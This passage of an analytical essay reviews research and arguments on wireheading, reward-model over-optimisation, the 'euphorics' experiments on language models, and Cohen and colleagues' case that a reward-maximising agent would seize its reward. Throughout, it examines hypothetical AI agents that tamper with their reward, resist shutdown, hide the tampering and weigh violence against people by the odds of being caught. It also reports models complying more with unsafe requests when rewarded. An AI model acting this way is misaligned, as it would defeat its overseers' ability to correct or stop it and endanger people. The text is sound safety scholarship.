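$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

An answer $y$ that the new policy gives 100 times as often as the old one contributes log 100, or about 4.6, to this average. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of $D$ from the reward during training, which keeps the model's answers close to text it might have written anyway. The penalty for gibberish is very large, since the original model would almost never have produced it. Zhang and colleagues' scores therefore show what scores a reward model can give, not what a normal training run would be likely to reach.

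*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also considers the accuracy of the proxy, which depends on how much preference data it has learned from. The gold model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The paper's formula accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The paper also finds that the whole process resembles picking from a series of random draws on a bell curve using only noisy comparisons.

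A simplified version of this task shows how a score can mislead even within its normal range. Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors vary just as much. The top score will be about 3.5 above the average, but half of that will come from the reward model's errors, so the winning answer's true quality will be only about 1.8 above average. A perfect judge would have picked an answer about 2.5 above average. More searching still improves true quality here, but by less than it raises the scores. True quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as errors that grow as the search moves away from familiar cases, as happens with $2a + b$ when $a$ goes beyond 1.

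The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes: scores rise, but quality eventually falls. It also cites work by Wolf and colleagues on repeatedly retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback. This slows the over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

Weaker effects may be visible in products that people use. Stories by the Chinese model R1 are criticised in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* as recognisable on sight, with italicised last words and endless contrasts. The post suggests that the likely cause is training on ratings from people with little preparation. This is plausible, but a recognisable style could have other sources, and nobody has a gold score for the quality of fiction.

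### Images that language models prefer

Unlike a reward model, a trained language model doesn't output scores, but researchers can ask it to choose between pairs of options and fit a preference score to its choices. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues optimised inputs to raise this score as far as possible. They call these inputs "euphorics" and their opposites, which lower the score, "dysphorics".

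According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the researchers started the image version with a 256-by-256-pixel square of random noise and adjusted the pixels for 500 steps. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image around step 75 and levelled off near 4.5. The finished images still look like noise to a person, but the models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, a woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden with a rainbow.

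Ren and colleagues then mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions of events and had models rank them all. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including one saying that cancer had been cured. This result is striking but not very informative, because the images were optimised to win this kind of comparison.

Measures that the search did not target are more informative. After models saw euphoric images, their ratings of their own wellbeing rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their open-ended writing became more positive. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so the images hadn't simply confused them. In another test, a model chose 100 times among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to better natural images, one to worse natural images, and one to dysphoric images.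 The model had to try each option once before choosing freely. Three models chose the euphoric images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, goes too far in comparing this behaviour to human addiction, because the models gave up nothing by making these choices, whereas the rats gave up food for stimulation. The models came closest to a sacrifice when the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for carrying out unsafe requests, which the models had been trained to refuse. Compliance rose, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than five.

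The images also had little or no effect on any model except the one they were made for, so they seem to exploit peculiarities of that network, as the glare exploits $2a + b$. Text gives the search less freedom, and the results look much more familiar. One euphoric text lists sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea. In contrived choices, models picked a text like this over saving a human life. *Geometric Frame Probes*, a set of small text generators, targets a model's internal activity instead of its stated choices, and its "euphoric" version produces prose that is only enthusiastic and forward-looking.

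None of these experiments involved a reward function, and researchers, not the models, did the optimising. A euphoric is hyperporn in the machine sense only if whatever drives the model's choices counts as a reward mechanism. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher Gioino interviewed, thinks it is unclear whether the models are expressing feelings or playing a character who would have them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes tests that don't depend on the answer, such as whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The measures agree well for euphorics, but the evidence that the state predicts behaviour elsewhere is weaker, because the repeated choices used the same images and the effect on unsafe requests was small.

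The post *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that raising a model's welfare should not damage its ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing, a condition directly relevant to wireheading. An image that raises a model's reported welfare however badly its work is going may damage that ability.

### Synthetic inputs in place of people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a trained AI may come to prefer strange synthetic inputs to real people. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Soares compares this to human tastes in food. Early humans liked sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily given the foods available, so an observer might have concluded that they cared about health. But their descendants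 invented Oreos and Doritos, which satisfy the same tastes without being healthy. An AI might likewise come to prefer something that accompanies helpfulness during training, such as signs of a satisfied user. It would help users while they were the only source of those signs, but would no longer need them once it could make a better source.

The book's online supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, generalises the point. Human bodies are symmetrical, but an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange the same atoms more symmetrically. An AI that valued the kinds of truth people tend to express could get them with fewer resources than it would need to keep people around to talk to. The supplement compares people to hens, which farmers keep in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. On this view, an AI will keep people alive and well only if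 it cares about people in particular.

Some evidence supports the premises. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that developers do not seem to have trained all of these preferences on purpose. For example, the models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The work on reward models also makes it plausible that the input with the highest learned score is very unlike anything natural.

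The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that developers had far better control over GPT-5 than over GPT-3. Soares replied that we should expect good behaviour in training whether an AI cares about the right things or about something that merely coincides with them. That is correct, but the case then depends on theory, the comparison with evolution, and odd failures such as chatbots that encourage psychosis.

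The comparison with evolution prompted an experiment. The book suggests that an outsider who knew what early humans ate might expect their descendants to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not foresee ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving the dish to about ten people. Six filled in a survey, none rated it below 7 out of 10, and two preferred it to ice cream. The survey can't settle much, because it covers only six people who were willing to try bear fat. A comment on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* argues that people could predict such tastes if they put in the work. This matters for AI because developers who could predict a model's strange preferences might be able to train against them.

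A more serious objection is that an AI won't necessarily pursue whatever scores highest. The glare's score of 21 is a reason to seek it out only for a system that is trying to raise the score. Many people know that heroin would give them more pleasure than anything else in their lives, and they avoid it for that reason. People can also watch pornography and still want a partner, because they want the partner rather than the strongest available response. An AI could similarly learn to care about the people it helps. It would then judge a plan to replace them with synthetic inputs by its present values, and reject the plan without ever sampling the inputs.

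Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that nearly human values would not be enough. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day for ever. One that wished to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its other tastes. This is a good reason to worry about values that are slightly wrong, but it doesn't show that an AI's values would be about inputs. The choice experiments with euphoric images give only a hint about whether they would be. Models kept returning to the images once they had seen them, but the images had little influence when safety training favoured a different choice.

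An AI that wants synthetic inputs might be manageable if a few images were enough to satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. The proposal works best if these preferences are the main way an AI departs from its developers' intentions. If the AI also wants to disempower them, satisfying its more easily satisfied preferences leaves it free to concentrate on that. The proposal also would not work for an AI that wanted as much stimulation as possible for as long as possible, because no fixed supply would be enough.

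## The argument that a reward maximiser would seize its reward signal

An AI that wanted as much stimulation as possible, for as long as possible, would have a reason to stop people from interrupting it, and so would any agent that plans ahead to collect reward. Such an agent might get its reward by rewriting a number in memory, or by putting hyperporn in front of its own camera, meaning images it has made to score as highly as possible. The argument that it would take control of its reward signal at people's expense has five premises.

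1. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward it will receive in future.
2. It can learn that its reward depends on the equipment that delivers it, and not only on the task.
3. It can act on that equipment.
4. Doing so brings a higher return than doing the task.
5. Keeping the reward safe conflicts with human interests.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that the agent would wirehead, which might do no harm beyond depriving its owner of a useful robot.

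The first premise describes a planner like the robot that works out the photograph trick, and researchers dispute whether ordinary training produces one. The purest example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a reward maximiser that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No real computer could run it, but much of the theory behind the argument concerns AIXI and its close variants.

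Everitt and colleagues support the second and third premises by pointing out that people can already understand how editing a reward function raises the reward. They find no principled reason why an advanced learner built to maximise reward could not do the same. This makes tampering possible in principle but leaves open how capable the learner must be. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the algorithms of its time usually had no access to their own workings and were not smart enough to understand them. It predicts that wireheading will become a bigger problem as algorithms improve.

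The fourth premise, that tampering yields more reward than the task, depends on the agent's situation, though it can look true by definition. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents a demonstration in which agents modelled on AIXI move around a small grid. One tile lets an agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number the software can safely handle and far more than the agent could earn by playing normally. But the programmers supplied the tile and put it within reach. In a real machine, tampering may take time or fail, and people may notice it, so it won't necessarily yield more reward than the task.

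### A magic box and a camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the argument. Michael Cohen goes through its assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The central example is a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody tells the agent how the world works, so it has to learn which actions make the number go up.

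The racing boat went wrong because its designers chose a poor measure. Cohen assumes a perfect measure and argues that the agent will still go wrong. Cohen therefore dislikes calling this failure "specification gaming", because the term suggests that more careful designers could have avoided it.

The agent's history supports two models of where reward comes from. On the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera reads. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models explain every past reward. Their predictions differ only when the numbers differ, for example when the box shows 0.6 but a sheet of paper reading "1" is held in front of the lens. The agent can create this situation by holding up the paper. Its reward will then be 1, because the equipment passes on whatever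 number the camera reads, and the distal model's prediction of 0.6 will be wrong.

If the agent leaves the camera alone, both models survive, and if it interferes, only the proximal model does, so no test can favour the other model. The designers might try to teach the agent that paper doesn't count by holding up sheets of paper during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as mistakes. But the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, on which reward equals what the camera sees *as long as nobody presses the button*. An agent that believed this would have a reason to keep people away from the button. Cohen thinks that enough training measures of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that an agent never considers it, and would like other researchers to find out whether they do.

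The difficulty, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". People who reward a robot for a clean floor mean to tell it something about the floor, but every reward they could send also fits the hypothesis that they simply want it to receive rewards. However, the paper test shows what the reward depends on, not what the agent should want. An agent that already cared about the number on the box would conclude only that paper can fool a camera, so the argument still needs its first premise.

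### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this example to a catastrophe.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so it will pay for information that is worth having.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
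4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan would let it secure its reward against everyone else.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents at any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what might earn points, test the guess, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. Many valuable jobs also require working out on the spot what counts as success. An agent could form hypotheses like this without planning rationally about them. Cohen has designed such an agent, but expects normal progress in the field to produce agents that do plan rationally.

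Whether an agent takes the proximal model seriously depends on its surroundings. A chess program can explain its rewards with a simple model in which it gets one when it wins. Its proximal model would have to include planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and some way of making that computer report a win that never happened. Cohen thinks a rational agent would ignore such a complicated model, and the program could hardly test it by making chess moves. A robot that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can add the proximal model with little extra complexity. The argument therefore applies much more to general-purpose agents than to specialised ones.

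The assumption that a takeover is possible has the least support. Cohen mainly argues that a rich choice of actions probably includes some way to take over, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it. The podcast's host, Fin, objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that several comparably capable AIs might keep one another in check. Cohen agreed that a takeover is hard but doubted that other AIs would help prevent one. If they also maximise reward, he argued, one very advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents could both contribute to a defence against comets. This answer works only if the other AIs also want reward and believe the offer, and they might have good reason to distrust a more capable agent.

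Cohen says the argument moves our uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which assumption they expect to fail.

### When tampering pays more than the task

The agent's choice between working and tampering depends on the size of the gain, the time it takes and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a robot's task pays 0.6 a step. To tamper, it has to stop work for ten steps, during which it earns nothing, and after that it receives 1 a step for ever. With the discount factor $\gamma$, the returns are

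$$G_{\text{task}} = \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{tamper}} = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the task is worth 60 and tampering about 90.4. If there is a probability $p$ that people catch the robot during those ten steps and permanently stop it from getting any more reward, tampering is worth $(1-p) \times 90.4$, which is more than the task unless $p$ exceeds about 34 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the task is worth 6 and tampering only about 3.5, so the robot keeps working even if there is no risk of being caught. Without that risk, the two plans are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.95.

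For a task that pays $a$ a step and a delay of $k$ steps, the robot tampers when

$$(1-p)\,\gamma^{k} > a.$$

A robot that already earns 0.95 a step gains nothing from tampering in this example, because its task is worth 95. Making the robot that earns 0.6 a step more patient has a limited effect. Even with $\gamma$ very close to 1, it would refuse to tamper if the risk were above 40 per cent, because it would be giving up a sure 0.6 for a chance of 1.

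Greater ability can matter more, because it lowers the chance of being stopped. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 50 per cent chance of being stopped, tampering is worth about 45 and the robot cleans. If a more capable version of the same robot faces a 20 per cent chance, tampering is worth about 72 and it tampers. Its behaviour changes, possibly without warning, even though its aim is the same. Cohen similarly says in the interview that misbehaving would be a poor plan for an agent that can't win, because it would get itself shut down. Slate Star Codex (2015) warns of learners that work well at the level of a dog and then of a person, but fail suddenly once they are far more capable.

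A sudden change of this kind requires the agent to judge its chances well, because an overconfident agent would try too early and its developers would see it fail. According to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will go on surviving, whatever the real risk. But it may still think that actions it has never tried would kill it. Such an agent could underestimate the danger of carrying on as usual and overestimate the danger of tampering.

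Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI and is one of Cohen's co-authors, was once less worried. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) considers whether AIXI would "take drugs" (hack its reward system) and answers that it probably would not, because the drugs would kill it and its long-term reward would be small, though it refers readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. In the example, this corresponds to a $p$ near 1. That may be right for a person injecting heroin, but a machine that rewrites a number in memory does itself no comparable damage, and the main danger to it comes from people who might notice.

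### The case for a harmless wirehead

Once a machine has maximum reward, it might simply stop. Something like this happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat, whom Yampolskiy quotes, recalled leaving Eurisko running overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

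*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a joke version of the idea that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made in 2018. Bach's "Lebowski theorem" holds that a superintelligent AI will never take on a job harder than hacking its own reward. The post *The Lebowski Theorem* develops the joke into a serious argument. If designers reward a machine for smiles, it could turn the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it could more easily send itself pictures of smiles or raise the counter directly. There seems to be a similar shortcut in every other story in which an AI destroys the world to satisfy a badly chosen reward. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that advanced AIs would therefore "brick" themselves, becoming unresponsive, and that safeguards would only delay this until an AI was clever enough to break them.

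The argument is a good reason to doubt that a reward maximiser would convert the solar system into smiles for the sake of the smiles. But it only compares ways of getting the reward, and leaves out what the machine must do to keep it. As a commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* points out, if a machine did nothing but hack its reward, people would turn it off within a few days. If it first built another AI to protect the reward, it could stay at the maximum until the sun burned out.

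In the worked example, the value of tampering depends on how long the reward lasts. Suppose the robot tampers successfully and then sits idle, and its owner notices the dirty floor and switches it off 20 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this plan is worth about 16.5, far less than the 60 the robot would have earned by cleaning. A patient planner that expected to be switched off would never choose to sit idle. It would either keep working or find a way to stop its owner from switching it off. Eurisko did not plan for Lenat's return in the morning, so its idle nights are weak evidence of how a machine that did plan for human intervention would behave.

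Selection would also favour agents that do not wirehead. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, discussing whether wireheading could explain why we see no alien civilisations, argues that those who wireheaded would leave the future to those who did not. Developers would select in a similar way. Nobody wants to pay for a machine that does nothing, so they would discard idle AIs and keep changing the design until they had one that kept acting.

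Other critics of the Lebowski argument expect an advanced AI to understand its real goal, so a chess machine would not count an edited score as a win. Supporters answer that if designers can make a machine understand chess well enough to refuse every way of cheating, they should also be able to make it understand that it must not harm people. The critics respond that designers have many chances to get the rule against harm wrong, and that one mistake could be enough to cause disaster. But a machine that refuses to cheat at chess is no longer trying to maximise its reward signal, so the argument about seizing reward doesn't apply to it, though it may be dangerous for other reasons.

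### Guarding the reward

According to *The shutdown problem*, we should generally expect an agent to resist shutdown because it can better achieve most goals if nobody shuts it down. Such an agent might disable its off-switch, make threats, copy itself to other servers or block people's access to its power source. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a broader version of this idea, in which even an agent with a harmless goal has reasons to gather resources, and doing so may cause a lot of harm as a side effect.

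Ring and Orseau tie the idea to wireheading by letting the environment in their delusion-box example rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either intact or replaced by the environment with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. An agent with intact code sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code survives, and maximising reward is the same as surviving. The result holds even though the reward never exceeds 1 and the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

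An agent could try to survive without using violence. Ring and Orseau suggest that a similar agent, one that pursues a goal instead of a reward, might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They also argue that an agent whose only aim is to survive will sometimes stop exploring, because an unfamiliar action might lead to a change in its code.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary of their paper in The Conversation, describes an agent that builds a fortress around its camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could interrupt the reward, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food. Whether an agent would go this far depends on its reward, how far ahead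 it looks, and what it counts as its own future.

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still make it more certain that the reward will continue. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, checking again is always worth slightly more to it than stopping. In Cohen's version, an agent can raise its chance of lasting maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a guaranteed reward of 1 a step is worth 100, so this improvement is worth 0.00009. If the agent can build extra defences while its reward keeps arriving, it loses nothing by doing so, and even this tiny gain is enough reason to build them.

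Such a small improvement also gives the agent a reason to be careful. Suppose it could get that improvement only through a war with humanity that it had a 1 per cent chance of losing. The risk would lower its expected return by 1 unit, more than 10,000 times the improvement. A secure agent with a bounded reward would leave people alone unless it was almost certain to win, or unless they were already a much bigger threat to it than comets. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on the final assumption about winning contests, because a gain this small favours taking everything only if the agent's superiority is overwhelming.

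*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories about AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto machines. Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't supply a goal. But an agent with no desire to dominate anyone would still build defences for a gain of 0.00009 if its reward were worth protecting and it had no reason to stop.

If the reward has no upper limit, the agent can keep increasing it as well as protecting it. Slate Star Codex imagines an AI that is supposed to cure cancer but sets its count of cures to the largest number its memory can hold, then acquires more memory to hold larger numbers. It could get that memory by turning other things, including human civilisation, into computers. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest number the memory can hold. Ten more digits would multiply the reward by about 1,000, so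 the agent would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of losing everything to get them.

That makes an unbounded agent more aggressive but also more reckless. In the worked example, if tampering gave a reward of 10<sup>16</sup> a step instead of 1, the robot would try it even with a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of success. People would probably catch many such robots while they were still weak. Most software, including the AIXIjs demonstration, also stores a reward in a fixed number of digits, so extra memory wouldn't help the agent unless it could also change the format. The story about cancer applies best to an AI that values the size of the number itself, however a computer stores it.

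The argument depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose people will switch off a wireheaded agent in 50 steps unless it stops them. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, it would lose about 60 per cent of its return, so it has a strong reason to resist. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would lose about 0.5 per cent, and even a small immediate loss of reward would outweigh the benefit of resisting. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts, and some researchers propose short horizons as a remedy. But a short-sighted agent that has already seized its reward might still fight someone who was about to switch it off.

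Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that a reward maximiser in their framework treats death the same as a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows how its environment works will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are bounded and never negative, as the magic box's are. If its rewards are always negative, it will seek death. In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the task worth −40 and successful tampering about −9.6. Immediate shutdown is worth 0, so the robot would do best to get itself switched off.

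In standard reinforcement learning, a change like this doesn't affect which plan is best, but it matters here because the value of death stays at 0. So whether an agent resists shutdown depends on how shutdown compares with its other prospects, and neither intelligence nor wanting reward automatically leads to resistance. Designers can't easily use this to make agents accept shutdown, since an agent that prefers being off to working is not much use. Martin and colleagues also caution that real agents may behave differently, because the ones they study are impossible to compute.

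Armstrong's *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an agent whose goals concern the world and not a reward signal. One of its modules scores possible plans, and another picks the plan with the highest score. If the second module becomes very good at getting high scores, it might rewire the scoring module and then protect it so that the high scores continue. A commenter asked why anyone would train the second module to maximise *future* scores, when its job is to choose well now. This is a good objection, because a module that maximises only the present score has no reason to protect the source of later ones. The same is true of an agent that maximises only its present reward.

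### Addicts as strategists

In *AGI and Wireheading*, a debate on a forum about brain-inspired AI, the opening post argues that a machine able to modify its own brain would get itself addicted to some easy reward, and would then be no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict. People with serious addictions often lose their jobs, health and friends, and rarely carry out ambitious plans.

One participant replied by describing two versions of a man whose only goal is to understand the brain. In the first, he reads neuroscience books without stopping to eat or sleep and drops dead after a couple of days. In the second, he charms investors, recruits good colleagues, steals secrets from private laboratories, and eats and sleeps well because he needs to stay healthy. The second man is far more likely to achieve his goal. The participant thought an AI could turn out like either man, depending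 on its design and training.

The danger depends largely on whether receiving reward interferes with thinking. In the human brain, dopamine seems to be involved in ordinary thought as well as in reward, which might explain why people cannot think clearly during an intense high. If an AI worked this way, somebody could turn it off. But for the kind of planner in this argument, reward is only a number it reads, and a large number need not disturb its reasoning. Ring and Orseau make this point about their reward maximiser, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* makes it about Cohen and colleagues' agent. An agent that had glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera could still plan well, and might get rid of any real person who could remove the photograph.

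Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser forges only its reward, so it can still see people approaching. Their agents that pursue a goal or try to predict their inputs have to replace what they see, which blinds them and makes them more like human drug users. A robot that watched its own hyperporn through its only camera would be blinded in the same way, and would be a poor guard unless it had other sensors or had arranged its defences beforehand.

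Another participant in the forum debate pointed out that addicts usually protect their supply by hiding the habit. They do just enough to avoid interference and rarely imprison or kill their families. An AI might likewise find an option that takes less effort than wiping out humanity, such as killing the first people who tried to switch it off and threatening everyone else. The participant estimated that it might have to kill dozens or hundreds of people before the rest gave up, so the AI would still be dangerous even if humanity survived.

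The first participant answered that an AI would economise on effort only if programmed to. A chess player in a winning position still takes another pawn if it makes victory slightly more certain. The participant added that addicts keep their other human motives, including a strong reluctance to kill their friends, which an AI might not have. Both replies are reasonable, but extra force brings extra risk, as in the war with a 1 per cent chance of defeat. If hiding is safer than fighting, a good strategist will hide. That could keep people safe for a while, but it would also make the wireheading harder to discover.

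## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward

The argument that an agent would seize and guard its reward applies only if the agent's goal is to get reward. All we know about the cleaning robot is that its training used reward. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether such training gives a system that goal.

### Reward as reinforcement

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, published an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". Many people had assumed that a system trained with reward would pursue reward once it was clever enough. Turner looked instead at what the training algorithm does with the number. In the simplest version, it changes the network's settings, $\theta$, after an action by

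$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave that action, and $\alpha$ is a small number that limits the size of the change. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation, and the return only sets how far to move. An action the robot never takes, such as the photograph trick, therefore gets no update.

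When the robot picks up a crumb, its network is processing information about crumbs, distances and motor commands, so the update strengthens those computations. Over time the robot develops something like an interest in dirt. Much later it may learn that a photograph would also produce points. But it judges that plan by the interests it already has, and the plan is poor by that standard because the floor stays dirty. The robot might also foresee that the extra points would strengthen its habit of holding up photographs, so that it would clean less in future. It therefore leaves the photograph alone, and training never reinforces the trick.

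Developers keep the networks that score highly, but Turner argues that this need not produce networks that want a high score. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, and hardly anyone wants that above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a cleaning robot gets a point exactly when dirt leaves the floor, a robot that wants the dirt gone will score as well as one that wants the point. Mathematical proofs that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return don't show that trained systems want reward either. They typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon damage itself, for instance by driving down the stairs.

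This is a convincing reply to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is less reliable as a prediction, because it depends on what a system is thinking about when it receives reward. Turner pointed out that people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. A language model, however, is trained on text about reward and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner admits having missed this and says reward-seeking now seems more likely than it did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

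Turner and Quintin Pope also developed a wider account of where values come from. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, summarized it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that reward builds up and particular situations activate. When a friend smiles at your joke, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to tell it, and many such moments add up to a friendship shard. *Shard Theory* applies the idea to trained networks and suggests that the shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another.

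On this account, a robot could have one shard that favours removing dirt, another that favours keeping its battery charged, and a weak one that favours points. The weak shard would favour the photograph, but the other two could outweigh it. It is therefore useful to ask how strongly a system favours reward and in which situations, though shard theory doesn't yet let anyone calculate this for a given course of training.

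### Planners with learned desires

Turner's essay dealt with algorithms that have no built-in planning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, considers agents that do plan. Such an agent has a model of the world and a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward that will follow from a situation. It can't use its reward function to score an event it only imagines, so it relies on the value function instead.

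Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a simple-minded "demon" that edits them. The demon acts only when the reward differs from what the agent expected, adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. If the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes that situation less appealing.

A participant in the forum debate *AGI and Wireheading* uses this mechanism to explain why an agent might not wirehead. Suppose an AI gets reward for earning money, and the computer stores the reward at memory address 0x3A902. "I get reward when I earn money" and "I get reward when the number at 0x3A902 is high" both fit everything the AI has experienced. But it will probably understand money first. If money already predicts its rewards correctly when it learns about the memory address, the learning process has no error to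 correct. The AI's desires would shift to the address only if it changed the number and experienced the result, and an AI that wants money has little reason to try. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added later.

Cohen's agent in the same position tampers with its reward because it picks whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. Byrnes's agent could hold the same beliefs about where reward comes from without acting on them. Most people respond to heroin this way, since hearing how good it feels doesn't make them crave it, though taking it might. The forum participant concludes that an untrained AI with easy access to its own reward would quickly get hooked, while a mature one might decline to use that access.

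The account also applies to hyperporn in the sense of inputs that an AI makes for itself. Byrnes's agent can desire only what its world model can represent, so it can't want an image it has never conceived of, however highly its reward function would score that image.

None of this makes the agent safe. Byrnes distinguishes a strong wireheading drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, from a weak one, in which it prefers more reward, other things being equal. A weak drive is quite likely, since the agent will sometimes be thinking about its reward when reward arrives. An agent that wants to keep its present desires also has a reason to sabotage the demon. It might take control of its reward equipment to stop the rewards from changing it, even if it doesn't want the rewards.

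### How training could still produce reward-seekers

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for machines that search through plans and rank them by predicted reward. AIXI is built to do this, as Turner accepts. Byrnes's planner avoids the photograph only because its value function underrates tampering. If it learned to predict the reward from tampering as accurately as the reward from cleaning, and ranked plans by those predictions, it would choose the photograph too. Language models are an intermediate case, because they don't usually have such a search built in but can write out several plans and compare them before they act.

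Varied training may also lead AI systems to pursue reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from the principle that training strengthens whichever motives lead to well-scored behaviour. If a system trains on 1,000 kinds of task, each scored in its own way, a motive that suits only one kind is strengthened in only one task out of 1,000. A motive to work out how each task is scored and act accordingly helps in all of them. It also works on new kinds of task, for which the system has no habits yet. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts.

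They also give reasons to doubt that this will happen. Developers may use only a few reward functions, in which case a few narrow motives would score just as well. Many current models also finish training without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

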